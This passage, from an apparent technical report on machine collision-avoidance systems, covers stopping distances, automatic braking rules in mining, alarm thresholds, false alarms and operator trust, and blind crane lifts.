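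Zones also slow work down. A construction manager in the Middle East told Cranes Today that he did without a system on a site with eight tower cranes because it caused unnecessary stoppages. SMIE's director replied that large, cost-conscious French contractors use the systems even where no law requires them. Neither gave figures, but the Construction Plant-hire Association agrees that cranes placed too close together will often work at low speed. On very tight sites it accepts a warning-only mode as a last resort, with a crane supervisor in attendance for every lift, so a site that gives up automatic stopping to work faster has to pay for another person.

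### How much distance a warning needs

A machine keeps moving at full speed while somebody or something reacts, and then needs more distance to brake. The total is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, and a the rate at which the brakes slow the machine. The figures below assume a delay of 1.5 seconds for an operator who hears a warning, 0.3 seconds for an automatic brake, and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared in both cases.

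| Speed | Operator brakes after a warning | System brakes by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 2.7 m | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |
| 10 km/h | 6.7 m | 3.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 18.6 m | 12.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 35.6 m | 25.6 m | 10.0 m |

*A warning lets the operator decide what to do only if enough distance is left to act on the decision.* At 20 km/h, an operator who hears the first warning when a person is 25 metres ahead has about a second to spare. If the warning comes at 15 metres, the operator can't stop in time, but an automatic brake still can. At 10 metres neither can prevent a collision, but the machine reaches the person at about 9 km/h with automatic braking, compared with about 18 km/h if the operator brakes after a warning.

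The table makes the warning look more effective than it is. An operator who has to look up, find the person and judge whether they are about to move needs more than 1.5 seconds, and each extra second at 20 km/h adds 5.6 metres to the stopping distance. In a blind lift, the delay is closer to 3 seconds, as in the earlier stair-core example. At 10 km/h, a warned operator takes about 3.4 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards the machine at 1.4 metres per second closes the gap by a further 4.7 metres.

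Moving the warning further out gives the operator more time, but it also sets off alarms for more people who were never in danger, and operators come to ignore such alarms. Braking performance can also change during the day. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the automatic stop from 20 km/h takes 22 metres instead of 12, so a zone set in dry weather is too short. Driving slower helps in all these cases. Halving the speed from 20 to 10 km/h cuts the warned operator's stopping distance by almost two thirds, so an early slow-down can give the operator time to decide whether to stop when there would otherwise be none.

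### What a sudden stop does to a suspended load

A haul truck that has stopped is usually safe, but a crane's load swings on, like the panel in the first example. For a long rope and a small angle, the sideways distance is

swing = v × √(L / g)

where L is the length of the rope and g is gravity. A load moving at 1 metre per second on a 20-metre rope swings about 1.4 metres past the point where the trolley stopped. It rises only 5 centimetres in doing so, so somebody standing beside its path gets little protection from the rise. On a 40-metre rope the swing is 2 metres. If the speed doubles, so does the swing.

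Gentler braking reduces the swing but lengthens the stopping distance. The next table applies the pendulum equations to the same load, assuming a constant braking rate, no wind and no help from the operator. With 20 metres of rope, a full swing there and back takes 9 seconds.

| Time the trolley takes to stop | Distance the trolley travels | Swing that remains | Furthest point the load reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
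| Instant | 0 m | 1.43 m | 1.43 m |
| 2.2 s | 1.12 m | 1.29 m | 2.41 m |
| 4.5 s | 2.24 m | 0.91 m | 3.15 m |
| 9.0 s | 4.49 m | None | 4.49 m |

The abrupt stop keeps the load closest to where the braking began, and the smooth stop lets it travel three times as far. If a person is 2 metres ahead of the load, the abrupt stop is better, even though the load swings afterwards. If the person is 5 metres or more ahead, the smooth stop is better because it leaves the load hanging still. A system that always brakes in the same way will therefore make the worse choice in one of these situations.

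Staged braking reduces the load swing caused by an abrupt stop. If a crane has already slowed to 0.3 metres per second, stopping it abruptly with the load on a 20-metre rope produces a swing of only 0.4 metres. But the slow-down also makes the load swing, so either the approach zone must be long enough for the operator to damp that swing before the final stop, or the buffer zone must be wide enough to contain it.

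These distances are a problem for systems meant to protect people near a load. According to Schock-Schmidtke and colleagues, industry rarely uses such systems, and existing products mainly keep cranes away from each other and from fixed zones. They simulated an alternative with three stereo cameras on the hook and software that looks for human shapes in the resulting 3D image. It slows or stops the load when a person is closer than a set distance, for example 2 metres. On a 20-metre rope, a load moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1.7 metres if the crane stopped instantly after a 0.3-second delay, and a load moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 2.6 metres, which is more than the threshold. No real crane can stop instantly, so real stopping distances would be longer. Schock-Schmidtke and colleagues say, though, that users can adjust the threshold to the load's weight and speed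 and to visibility.

Poor visibility lowered the software's confidence that it had found a person. Across 25 simulated scenarios, its average confidence was 0.88 in sun, 0.71 in rain and 0.53 in fog, where parts of the body, often the legs, disappeared from the image. These are the software's own scores and do not measure the share of people it missed. Nobody has yet tried the system on a real site.

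### When holding still is the dangerous choice

An automatic stop can leave the panel hanging above a walkway, and permission to make the load safe helps only if the system still lets the operator move it away. The designer quoted above builds systems that slow or cut only the dangerous movements, leave the others free, and can give the driver the reason. Whoever sets the zones still has to check that together they leave enough room to move a load to safety. If the panel hangs in a narrow gap between crane B's buffer zone and a railway that the site has also marked as forbidden, the operator may be able to do little more than hoist or lower it.

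Equipment suppliers disagree about whether a crane system should cut movements. In KHL's *Extrasensory perfection* (2017), a trade article, the Canadian maker Cranesmart argues that a *function lockout*, which cuts a crane movement, prevents accidents faster than an operator reacting to a warning. It also says lockouts help less experienced operators, who may choose the wrong response. Peter McKee, whose US company sells communication systems for cranes, wants anti-collision systems to sound an alarm without cutting the movement. He gives the example of a crane that has to hold a load in place, perhaps for a long time, until the crew has secured it. Cutting the swing function at that point, he argues, could create a hazard.

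Both companies have products to sell, and neither cites a trial. The stopping distances support Cranesmart whenever the crane is moving fast towards something. But in McKee's case the crane is almost stationary, and the operator needs to make small corrections to hold the load in place. A system that limits the crane to low speed near the other jib would address most of his objection while keeping the protection at full speed.

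Israeli consultant Felix Weinstein described a similar arrangement to Cranes Today. Many Israeli cranes are too old to be fitted easily with an anti-collision system, so a switch on the slewing ring stops each crane at the edge of the area it shares with another. The operator looks around for obstacles, presses a button and continues through the shared area at reduced speed, in contact with the other operator and a signaller. If both cranes need the area, the signaller chooses which one goes first. The crane stops predictably, before anything is close, so the operator has time to decide whether to continue. But an operator who presses the button fifty times a day may stop looking around first. According to the designer in Cranes Today, Singapore went further by forbidding overlap and enforcing the ban with limit switches.

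### What makers offer now

Current products differ in how much of the abort decision they leave to the operator. Develon offers a system called E-Stop as an option on its Series 9 crawler excavators. According to the company's account in the trade magazine Plant & Civil Engineer, six cameras and three radar sensors scan for people up to 13 metres away. When the system detects someone, it warns the operator. It slows the machine if the person is within 6 metres, and stops swing and reverse movements within 4 metres. It responds only to people, so a pile of blocks does not stop work. The operator keeps control of other movements, such as digging and driving forward.

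These distances look generous for reversing. Under the assumptions above, an excavator backing up at 5 km/h would need about 1.1 metres to stop automatically, so it would stop nearly 3 metres short of a person 4 metres behind it. Stopping a swing in time is harder. If the upper body turns at 8 revolutions a minute, a bucket 6 metres from the centre moves at 5 metres per second and covers 1.5 metres before the brakes begin to act. A bucket at full reach can also hit somebody well over 4 metres from the machine's body. A buyer should therefore ask where the system measures the 4 metres from, and watch it stop a full-speed swing with the arm extended. Develon predicts a substantial reduction in accidents, but the article includes no test or accident results.

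A port system in South Korea leaves stopping entirely to the driver. PortNews (2026) reports that Busan New Container Terminal put the system into service on 16 September 2026 to protect workers from straddle carriers, tall vehicles that carry containers between their legs. Satellite positioning tracks about 70 vehicles, and 28 AI cameras on 14 quayside cranes locate the workers, who wear no tags. The system calculates the distance between worker and vehicle and warns the driver at 15, 10 and 5 metres, but only if both are in the same lane. PortNews also describes a record of near misses, but no automatic braking.

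Whether those warnings come early enough depends on the carrier's speed. Under the same assumptions as before, a driver who reacts to the 15-metre warning can stop in time from up to about 17 km/h. The limit is about 13 km/h for the 10-metre warning and about 8 km/h for the 5-metre warning. The lane rule prevents many needless alarms, but a worker who steps in from the next lane triggers no warning until then, however close the carrier already is. In that case, the 5-metre warning may be the only one the driver gets.

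CyberLogitec says the system it supplied located vehicles to within 3 centimetres and workers to within 20 in field tests. These figures measure location accuracy but don't cover how often the system misses somebody, how drivers respond or whether collisions have fallen. The system had been running for only a few weeks by early October. Neither the Busan nor the Develon report cites an independent trial.

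Large cranes are getting similar warning systems. Koo, a reporter for the Korean newspaper Herald Business, describes a 150-tonne crawler crane with AI that estimates distances between workers, loads and structures to within about 0.3 metres, and software that predicts when the crane may tip. The developers built these systems to inform the operator, who still decides whether to stop. Leaving that decision to the operator may be sensible when the crane is at risk of tipping, since an abrupt stop with a heavy load on a long boom can itself tip the crane over.

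### Mines where the law requires automatic braking

Mining regulators have gone further than construction regulators in taking the decision to stop away from people. The most familiar case is the *continuous mining machine*, which cuts coal from the face in US underground mines. Operators often run it by remote control while standing close by, so the machine may crush its own operator. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA, 2015) counted 35 deaths since 1984 in which these machines pinned, crushed or struck miners. It then required proximity detection on machines that move from place to place, and projected that the rule would prevent 49 injuries and 9 deaths in ten years. Nine deaths is about four fifths of the average toll per decade since 1984, so MSHA expected the systems to prevent most such deaths. Testing this forecast would require a count of deaths since the rule took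 effect.

The rule, 30 CFR 75.1732, requires the system to warn miners before it stops the machine, using sound and light on the device they wear and light on the machine (text from the legal publisher FindLaw, as of January 2025). When the machine is travelling or repositioning, it must stop before it touches a miner. The system must also keep the machine from moving if a machine-mounted part of the system has failed, except to reach a safe place for repair, and then only with a warning signal. The last deadline for older machines passed in March 2018. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Mobile Machines in Underground Mines* (2015) proposed a similar duty for other mobile machines, but section 75.1732 still covered only continuous mining machines in January 2025.

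South Africa applies the same idea to vehicles that run on wheels or tracks, which its law calls trackless mobile machinery. Under the Department of Mineral Resources' *Regulations Relating to Machinery and Equipment* (2015), mines with a significant risk of collision must have systems that detect pedestrians near underground diesel machines and warn both the driver and the pedestrian. If nobody acts, the system must slow the machine to a safe speed and then apply the brakes. Diesel vehicles in opencast mines must have systems that respond in the same way to other diesel vehicles. These systems must *fail to safe*, meaning that they perform their function without harming anybody or needing a person to intervene.

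The South African wording gives the driver the first chance to act but sets no distances. According to the stopping formula, at 20 km/h the automatic brake has to start its own sequence by 12 metres, or sooner if the machine first slows to a safe speed, so the warning must come well before 18.6 metres for the driver to have any chance to act first. A system that first warns at 14 metres might satisfy the regulation's wording, but the driver would have no time to act before the brakes did.

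The minister held back the automatic braking clauses for diesel machines in 2015. They took effect on 21 December 2022 with no transition period, according to Le Roux (2023) in *Mine Health And Safety Regulations*. Mining Focus Africa's *South Africa’s DMRE puts Level 9 vehicle intervention for collision avoidance* understood that most mines did not comply at that point and would have to apply for exemptions with detailed timelines. "Level 9" is the industry's label for automatic intervention. Mines had reported 17 deaths involving trackless machines in 2022 and 16 in 2021, according to Mining Weekly's *Trackless mobile machinery one of mining’s burning issues, ENSafrica webinar hears*. These counts give a baseline for the rule but do not measure its effect. Incidents have persisted since, and they are the starting point for a study of South African mineworkers by Mashilo (2025), *Mandatory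 collision avoidance systems*.

Manufacturers now sell machines for this market. Mining Focus Africa's *Komatsu South Africa Achieves TRL4 Certification For Surface Mining Collision Prevention* reports that a Komatsu machine passed tests under a framework of the Minerals Council, the mining industry's association, and was certified as able to brake or cut its drive when the system detects an imminent collision. The last tests took place in a cordoned-off area at a customer's mine. The certificate is better evidence than marketing material, but a cordoned-off area lacks the dust, traffic and hurried drivers of a working pit. In September 2026 the technology company Hexagon launched its own vehicle intervention system for surface mines worldwide, according to Arnoldi's (2026) *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale*, which relies on the company's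 claims.

Two fatal accidents with underground locomotives in July 2026 give reason for caution about all of these systems. Implats, a South African platinum producer, stopped its Rustenburg operations for several days afterwards. The company said the locomotives carried sensors to cut their drive when two came close, yet in the second accident one hit another that was standing still while a crew put a derailed wagon back on the track. Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026) reports that investigators had not yet found the cause. A Minerals Council official blamed the recent general rise in rail deaths on poor maintenance and lack of understanding. The trackless rules exclude locomotives, but the second accident is relevant to any mine that relies on an automatic stop, because drivers and ground crews may take less care when they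 expect the machine to brake.

### Acting late: the F-16's automatic recovery

Aviation has the best-known example of a system that leaves the decision to a person until almost the last moment. In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and continually calculates whether an immediate pull-up would still clear the ground. Just before a pull-up would come too late, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness under high acceleration and could not have responded to a warning.

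Its developers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to preventing collisions. A recovery that interrupts a pilot who is deliberately flying low counts as a nuisance, so test pilots flew towards the ground to find out how late an alert pilot would still choose to pull up. The developers then set the automatic recovery to begin after that point. Marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as the automatic recovery approaches, and the pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

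Pilots' trust seems to have followed from these choices. Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied the test pilots in 2016 and found that their trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. In 2017 Ho's group published interviews with operational F-16 pilots from the first year of use. Most trusted the system, partly because of its reputation, which included stories of aircraft it had saved. These interviews record what highly trained volunteers believed about a system on one aircraft, so they cannot show how a crane operator would behave.

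The principle carries over quite well to a haul truck. If a truck travelling at 20 km/h warns its driver of a person 25 metres ahead and the driver reacts within 1.5 seconds, braking begins about 17 metres from the person. A system that recalculates the stopping distance as the truck slows then does not need to intervene. It brakes only when the driver has not responded, so drivers seldom see it interfere. The margin has to be wider than the F-16's, however, because people move and dust can obscure the truck's sensors, while the jet avoids fixed terrain using a stored map.

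Waiting until the last moment to intervene suits cranes badly. The F-16's recovery takes it upward into empty air, and the pilot loses little by a hard manoeuvre. A crane stopped at the last moment has to brake hardest, from full speed, which makes the load swing furthest. It is better for Crane A's anti-collision system to slow the jib early, even though the operator will find some of those slow-downs unnecessary, and to stop abruptly only when a person appears close to the load without warning.

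## Setting alarms that operators will still act on

Early warnings also sound for people who were never in danger, so whoever sets up the system has to choose how many needless warnings to accept to catch one more real danger. Suppliers usually accept many, because failing to detect a person in danger is far worse than wasting a second. That reasoning holds for any single warning, but over months of work it can produce an alarm that operators ignore.

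### How a threshold works

*Signal detection theory* is the standard way to describe this choice. Any warning system, like the AI person-detector described earlier, scores each situation and warns when the score exceeds a threshold. Each movement then has one of four outcomes.

| | System warns | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hit | Miss |
| No danger | False alarm | Correct silence |

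The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous situations that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe situations that do. The scores of safe and dangerous situations overlap. A half-hidden worker, for example, may score no higher than a flapping tarpaulin. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the site needs a better sensor, a better model or a cleaner lens.

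The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given what the sensors have picked up. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Warning is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/10,001, so the system should warn whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.01 percent. About 10,000 in every 10,001 warnings that only just pass this threshold are false. Designers of mine-hunting sonar software also choose a low threshold to avoid misses, according to *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021).

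The cost of a miss is lower than the cost of an injury, because not every missed danger hurts somebody and the operator or signal person may notice it anyway. If they would notice nine dangers in ten without the system, the cost of a miss falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to about 0.1 percent. Operators are less likely to notice a danger in a blind lift, so the same crane may need a lower threshold behind the stair core than above the lorry road. Estimates of C_false tend to be too low, because they usually count the seconds an operator loses but leave out how a false alarm affects the operator's response to the next warning.

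### When danger is rare

Suppose a crane makes 10,000 movements, of which 10 are dangerous, and the system detects 95 percent of them. It gives 9.5 true warnings on average. If it also gives false warnings for 1 percent of the safe movements, there are about 100 false warnings, and only about 9 percent of all warnings are true. Cutting that false alarm rate to 0.1 percent reduces the false warnings to about 10, so about 49 percent of all warnings are true.

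A supplier could truthfully describe the worse of these two systems as 99 percent accurate, because it is right about 9,900 of the 10,000 movements. A system that never warned would be right about 9,990. The same problem affects a rule of thumb that *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats from earlier research, that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable may be worse than none. A buyer can't apply this rule to a crane alarm without first knowing whether "reliable" describes all movements or only the warnings.

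Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent without missing more dangers takes a better detector. Raising the threshold on the existing detector reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. The next table compares three thresholds on the same detector. It assumes that the scores of safe and dangerous movements follow bell curves of equal width, and it treats one miss as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

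| Threshold | Dangers missed, out of 10 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (set by the cost rule) | 0.05 | 799 | 1.2 percent | 1,300 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 100 | 9 percent | 5,100 |
| High | 1.9 | 10 | 45 percent | 18,900 |

The low threshold is by far the cheapest, but it gives the operator about 80 false warnings for every true one. On a crane that makes 200 movements a day, that is 16 false warnings a day and one true warning every five days, so the operator gets used to finding nothing wrong.

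The last column also assumes that operators act on every warning. If they act on all the warnings from the high threshold, the low threshold catches fewer dangers as soon as they act on less than about 82 percent of its warnings (8.1 detected dangers divided by 9.95). *The cost rule finds the best threshold for the system alone, which may not be the best one for the system and its operator together.*

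A false alarm rate also means little until the buyer knows what the supplier counted. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hazards that cameras cannot see. Its developers set a limit on false alarms and chose the threshold that met it. The limit applied to short stretches of time, so 1 percent produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and 5 percent produced 262. These estimates are rough, since the developers had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings and the 58 comes from six alarms. Even so, a system that gave one false alarm a minute would be useless in a crane cab, and a buyer will learn more by asking for false warnings per shift than for a percentage.

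### What operators do with a frequently wrong alarm

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has often been false. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. These false alarms measurably slowed the response to real events. The figures are second-hand and come from hospitals, not heavy machinery, but the share of false alarms is close to that of the low and middle thresholds in the table.

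Ruff (2006), in *Evaluation of a radar-based proximity warning system for off-highway dump trucks*, fitted radar and cameras to a 260-ton haul truck at a copper mine in Arizona. He recorded every reversing movement for seven days of normal work, then compared each alarm with the video. The truck reversed 618 times and the radar gave 580 alarms. Of these, 102 (18 percent) were false, set off by ruts, small rocks or plants. Another 243 (42 percent) were *nuisance alarms*, caused by real objects that the driver already knew about and that posed little risk, such as the rock pile where the truck was backing up to load. The remaining 235 (41 percent) called for action or extra care.

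This was a good alarm by the standards of the crane example, because more than four in ten warnings were useful. The driver also had good reason to be careful, since the truck has to back up to the edge of a drop to dump its load. Yet at the end of shifts the researchers found that somebody had disabled the sound. Other evidence of the drivers' views was anecdotal. Drivers found the alarm annoying because it pulsed continuously, and faster as an object came closer, so the test cannot separate the effect of needless alarms from that of an unpleasant noise. The test also covered only one truck, and Ruff did not measure how quickly the drivers responded.

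### A toy-crane experiment on trust

The closest experiment to work in a crane cab is much more artificial. Zhou and Xu (2025), in *Examining Factors of Human-AI Trust*, recruited 24 students aged 20 to 25 at Chang'an University in China, half of them women. Each student moved objects with a remote-controlled toy tower crane 132 centimetres high, while a tablet to their right played video from a simulated system for detecting people under the hook. When an alarm sounded, the student looked at the tablet. The alarm was true if the video showed a worker passing below and false otherwise. The student then rated their trust in the system aloud from 1 to 10, based on all the alarms so far. Each student did three runs of about five minutes, with six alarms in each.

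Zhou and Xu randomly assigned 12 students to a system with one third of its alarms false and 12 to a system with two thirds false. Mean trust was 7.1 in the group with fewer false alarms and 5.1 in the other. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 3.0 points, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. The students' gender and initial acceptance of the technology made no significant difference, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 24.

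Zhou and Xu use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that were false, which was two of six in one group and four of six in the other. The videos also included four clips without an alarm. If those were all safe, the actual false alarm rates, meaning the share of safe clips with an alarm, were 33 percent (two of six) and 50 percent (four of eight). The difference matters when comparing the experiment with a supplier's data sheet. In the crane example, a false alarm rate of only 1 percent means that 91 percent of alarms are false, a far higher share than either group experienced.

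The experiment also measured students' stated trust, not whether they stopped the crane. Zhou and Xu recorded whether students chose to believe each alarm, but the paper does not report the results. Stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with automated advice, rated trust and compliance correlated at 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. Zhou and Xu's students also rated the system straight after learning whether the alarm was true, so their ratings may largely reflect a running count of true and false alarms. No crane operators took part, and nobody was under the hook. The paper's conclusion about "tower crane drivers" therefore goes further than its evidence, which shows that novices notice false alarms and rate a system lower because of them.

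### False alarms that the operator can understand

Some needless alarms do less damage than others. In the driving simulator experiment described earlier, Lees and Lee distinguished an *unnecessary alarm*, which the driver does not need but can see the reason for, from a false alarm, which seems random to the driver. Every driver met 12 harmless events, such as a parked car straightening up, and five that required braking or steering. One group heard an alarm at each harmless event, while another heard the same number of needless alarms 100 metres before or after the events.

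Drivers braked after 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms, slowing by an average of 3.35 metres per second, and after 35 percent of the false alarms, slowing by 0.23. Part of this gap is expected, because drivers who heard unnecessary alarms also had something in front of them to brake for. Four later events, which were dangerous and where both groups heard a correct alarm, give a more useful comparison. Drivers with a history of unnecessary alarms braked more often than every other group, including drivers whose system had never been wrong. Those with a history of false alarms braked less and swerved more, much like drivers with no system. On a scale from 1 to 5, mean trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with false alarms.

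Lees and Lee concluded that designers should work harder to eliminate false alarms than unnecessary ones. By that reasoning, warning operator A that crane B's jib is near would do little harm even if A has already seen it, while a false report of a person beside an empty pallet would do more. But Lees and Lee acknowledged that their experiment could detect only large effects, and their groups did not differ at the last and most sudden event. Collisions were also rare and spread fairly evenly over the groups. The whole drive took only 27 minutes, and operators may accept understandable alarms for an hour but tire of them over a week. Lees and Lee also warn that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying. Ruff's drivers could understand their nuisance alarms, since they could see the rock pile, but somebody still switched off the sound.

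How obvious a mistake is also affects trust. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research in which people lost the most trust when the system misidentified a target they found easy to identify. Operators may therefore lose more trust in a person-detector that mistakes a bollard for a person in bright daylight than in one that mistakes a vague shape in dust. Lees and Lee add that a more complex system could give fewer false alarms but have a larger proportion of these easy mistakes, which would undermine the gain. Sites that review their alarm recordings should therefore look first for errors that would be obvious to an operator.

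### How the warning sounds

*Evaluation Of Proximity Warning Devices*, an early report for US mining regulators, examined crane devices meant to sound an alarm 10 feet from an overhead power line. It found that some alarms were inaudible, that readings changed with the boom's length and direction, and that the devices were unreliable near several circuits at once.

Pizarro, Price and Beliveau (1997), in *Auditory collision warning signals for crane operation*, tested how an alarm for nearby power lines should sound. People in a laboratory steered a simple driving simulation, chosen to demand about as much attention as moving a crane. They had to decide when to brake using only a pulsing alarm that indicated how near a simulated power line was. The researchers varied the alarm's pulse rate, its pulse pattern and its *onset distance*, the distance from the line at which it began. People braked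 appropriately when the onset distance was moderate and the pulse rate low. The pattern made little difference unless the alarm began extremely close to the line. The experiment grew out of Pizarro's 1994 master's thesis, *Pulse rate, pulse pattern, and onset distance effects on subject braking responses*, in which people also preferred a moderate onset distance and a low pulse rate.

Their preference for slow pulses fits the complaints about Ruff's accelerating alarm, although a haul truck and a power line are quite different. The onset distance is also a threshold, because an alarm that begins further out will sound during more lifts that would never have touched the line. Pizarro and his colleagues isolated the effect of the sound by giving their subjects no view of the line, but a real operator would look up on hearing the alarm. Their results can help a manufacturer choose a sound, but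 they do not show whether an operator would still heed it after a month of needless warnings.

### Do false alarms and misses do different kinds of damage?

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that a rational operator should comply more with warnings the more often they are true, and rely more on silence the more often it is right. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. If this is correct, a site can choose the alarm threshold according to which behaviour it is more worried about.

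Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, challenged the idea that the two are separate. They found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. This is plausible, because an operator who has checked ten empty landing places may decide that the system is poor, and then also doubt it when it gives no alarm. If so, false alarms are more damaging than misses, at least in their effect on the operator's behaviour.

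The most recent review supports Meyer more than Dixon. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often complied with alarms without checking as the share of true alarms rose (regression coefficient 0.74), and more often relied on silence without checking as the share of correct silences rose (0.89). In his own experiment, 125 people divided their attention between a tracking task and images that might contain a threat. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how often each proved right.

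Schuler also counted a third response, which both sides of the debate can overlook. People often *cross-checked*, meaning they looked for themselves before deciding, and they did so more when the system was less reliable. For a crane operator with several seconds to spare, this may be the best response to a doubtful warning. A study that counts only unchecked stops as successes will make such an operator look careless. Cross-checking becomes dangerous, however, when the distance is short.

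People may also doubt alarms too much. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises earlier studies, most of which found that people underused alarm systems, so the person and the system together often performed worse than the system alone. There is also some evidence of over-reliance. In Lees and Lee's experiment, undistracted drivers with a perfectly accurate system reacted more slowly to dangers than undistracted drivers with no system, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the alarm.

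Unlike crane operators, the participants in these experiments saw many errors in a short time and could learn from them. In the crane example, when the system gives no warning, there is no danger more than 99.9 percent of the time at all three thresholds, so no operator could tell the thresholds apart by their misses. At 200 movements a day, the high threshold misses one danger about every 26 working days, and the operator learns of it only if somebody else notices. False warnings come every day or every week. Whatever experiments show about compliance and reliance, operators on site will form their opinion of the system mainly from its false alarms, even though the misses, which few people will see, will do most of the harm.

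### Grading, filtering and explaining warnings

Grading the warning is a simple way to keep a low threshold without constant noise. After his test, Ruff and the manufacturer changed the radar alarm to give three quick pulses when it first detected an object, then stay quiet until the object entered the nearest zone, when it sounded continuously. Lights on the display showed the distance throughout. The pulses were a signal to check the camera, since few of the alarms had required immediate braking. Ruff was still testing whether drivers would accept the change.

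Ruff wanted the nearest zone to end 4.6 metres from the rear axle. Under the assumptions in the earlier stopping table, a driver who reacts only to the continuous sound can stop within that distance from about 7.5 km/h. The real margin is smaller because the tyres extend behind the axle. At higher speeds, the continuous sound would have to start earlier, or the driver would have to act on the quick pulses.

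A system can also grade its warnings by probability. Suppose the crane system sounds a loud alarm above the high threshold and only lights a lamp between the low and high thresholds. The operator hears roughly 18 alarms in 10,000 movements, and nearly half are true. The lamp comes on about 790 times, and fewer than two of those cases involve a danger. Operators will probably stop looking at a lamp that is right once in 430 times. If they do, the site misses almost two dangers in ten, the same as with the high threshold alone, so keeping the lamp makes nothing worse.

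Filtering removes warnings in situations that somebody has judged harmless. Busan's lane rule does this, but it warns late when a worker steps across. Ruff's radar was filtered in a less obvious way. It had raised false alarms at the truck's own rear tyres, so the researchers calibrated it to ignore the tyres, and it could then miss a person within 3 metres of the rear axle. Ruff reported no missed alarms in 618 reversals, but he counted only objects inside the area that the calibrated radar covered, so the count would have left out a person beside the tyres.

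A site can estimate whether a filter would help. At the middle threshold, which gives 100 false warnings and 9.5 true ones, a filter might remove 80 of the false warnings and one in 20 of the true ones. The share of warnings that are true would then rise from 9 to 31 percent. If operators act on every warning, the filter does more harm than good, because it saves 80 false alarms but adds misses that are as bad as 4,750 false alarms. If operators ignore some warnings, the filter can become worthwhile. Where they acted on 60 percent of warnings before the filter, they will respond to more real dangers with it as long as they act on more than about 63 percent afterwards. Nobody can know in advance what share they will act on, so the site has to watch what operators do before and after the change.

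Filtering by task is riskier than filtering by place. Silencing the alarm on Ruff's truck whenever it backs towards the rock pile in the loading area would remove many of the nuisance alarms, but it would also silence the alarm for a mechanic standing there. A safer filter would ignore the pile and still respond to people, which requires a sensor that can tell people from rock.

Showing the reason for a warning removes no true warnings, and the difference between unnecessary and false alarms in Lees and Lee's experiment suggests that it could help. The system might outline the shape it has taken for a person, or name the jib that is too close. Ruff proposed putting the radar's distance reading on the camera picture so that the driver would have only one screen to check. Studying the picture takes time and attention while the truck keeps moving. An outline can also mislead. If it surrounds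 a pallet, the operator may dismiss the warning without noticing the man behind it. Reasons are therefore most useful on early warnings, and operators should be able to act on an urgent warning without reading anything.

Telling operators how often warnings are true is easier still, but the gain seems small. In Schuler's experiments, people who were told this adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience. The information could help more on a crane, where operators need months to gain that experience, but a supplier's figure from a clean test yard would lead them to expect more reliable warnings than they get on site.

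After any change of threshold or filter, the site needs a new test of what the system misses. Dangers are too rare in ordinary work to test this quickly. If 10 in every 10,000 movements involve a danger, a crane that makes 200 movements a day will take about 295 working days to encounter 59 dangers. The site can instead stage 59 dangers with a dummy, in the dust, rain and poor light that operators face. If the system detects all of them, the site can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 95 percent of dangers like those.

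## Using cameras and 3D displays in blind lifts

A plain camera never raises a false alarm, because the operator decides what the picture means. Crane operators need cameras mostly for blind lifts, which can take up a large part of the working day. In *Quantitative analysis of blind tower-crane lifts using laser-scanning information*, Shapira, Filin and Wicnudel (2014) modelled what the operator of one tower crane could see from the cab and found that 28 percent of the crane's work area was invisible. They also timed the crane's work by hand and found that 35 percent of its half-cycles (trips in one direction) involved blind lifting.

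These figures are for a single crane, and the share elsewhere will depend on the crane's position and the building's shape. The model also suits only buildings whose walls rise straight up from their footprint. But planners can use it to decide where to put the crane, storage areas and signal persons, and moving a landing place a few metres may sometimes remove the blind lift.

### Running the lift by radio

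OSHA's *Signals* (2012) requires US employers to provide a signal person when the operator lacks a full view of the load's path or of the area near or at its landing place. The operator or the person handling the load can also require one for safety reasons specific to the site. The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw. To qualify, a signal person must understand the signals used on the site and be competent in using them, according to OSHA's fact sheet *Subpart CC*.

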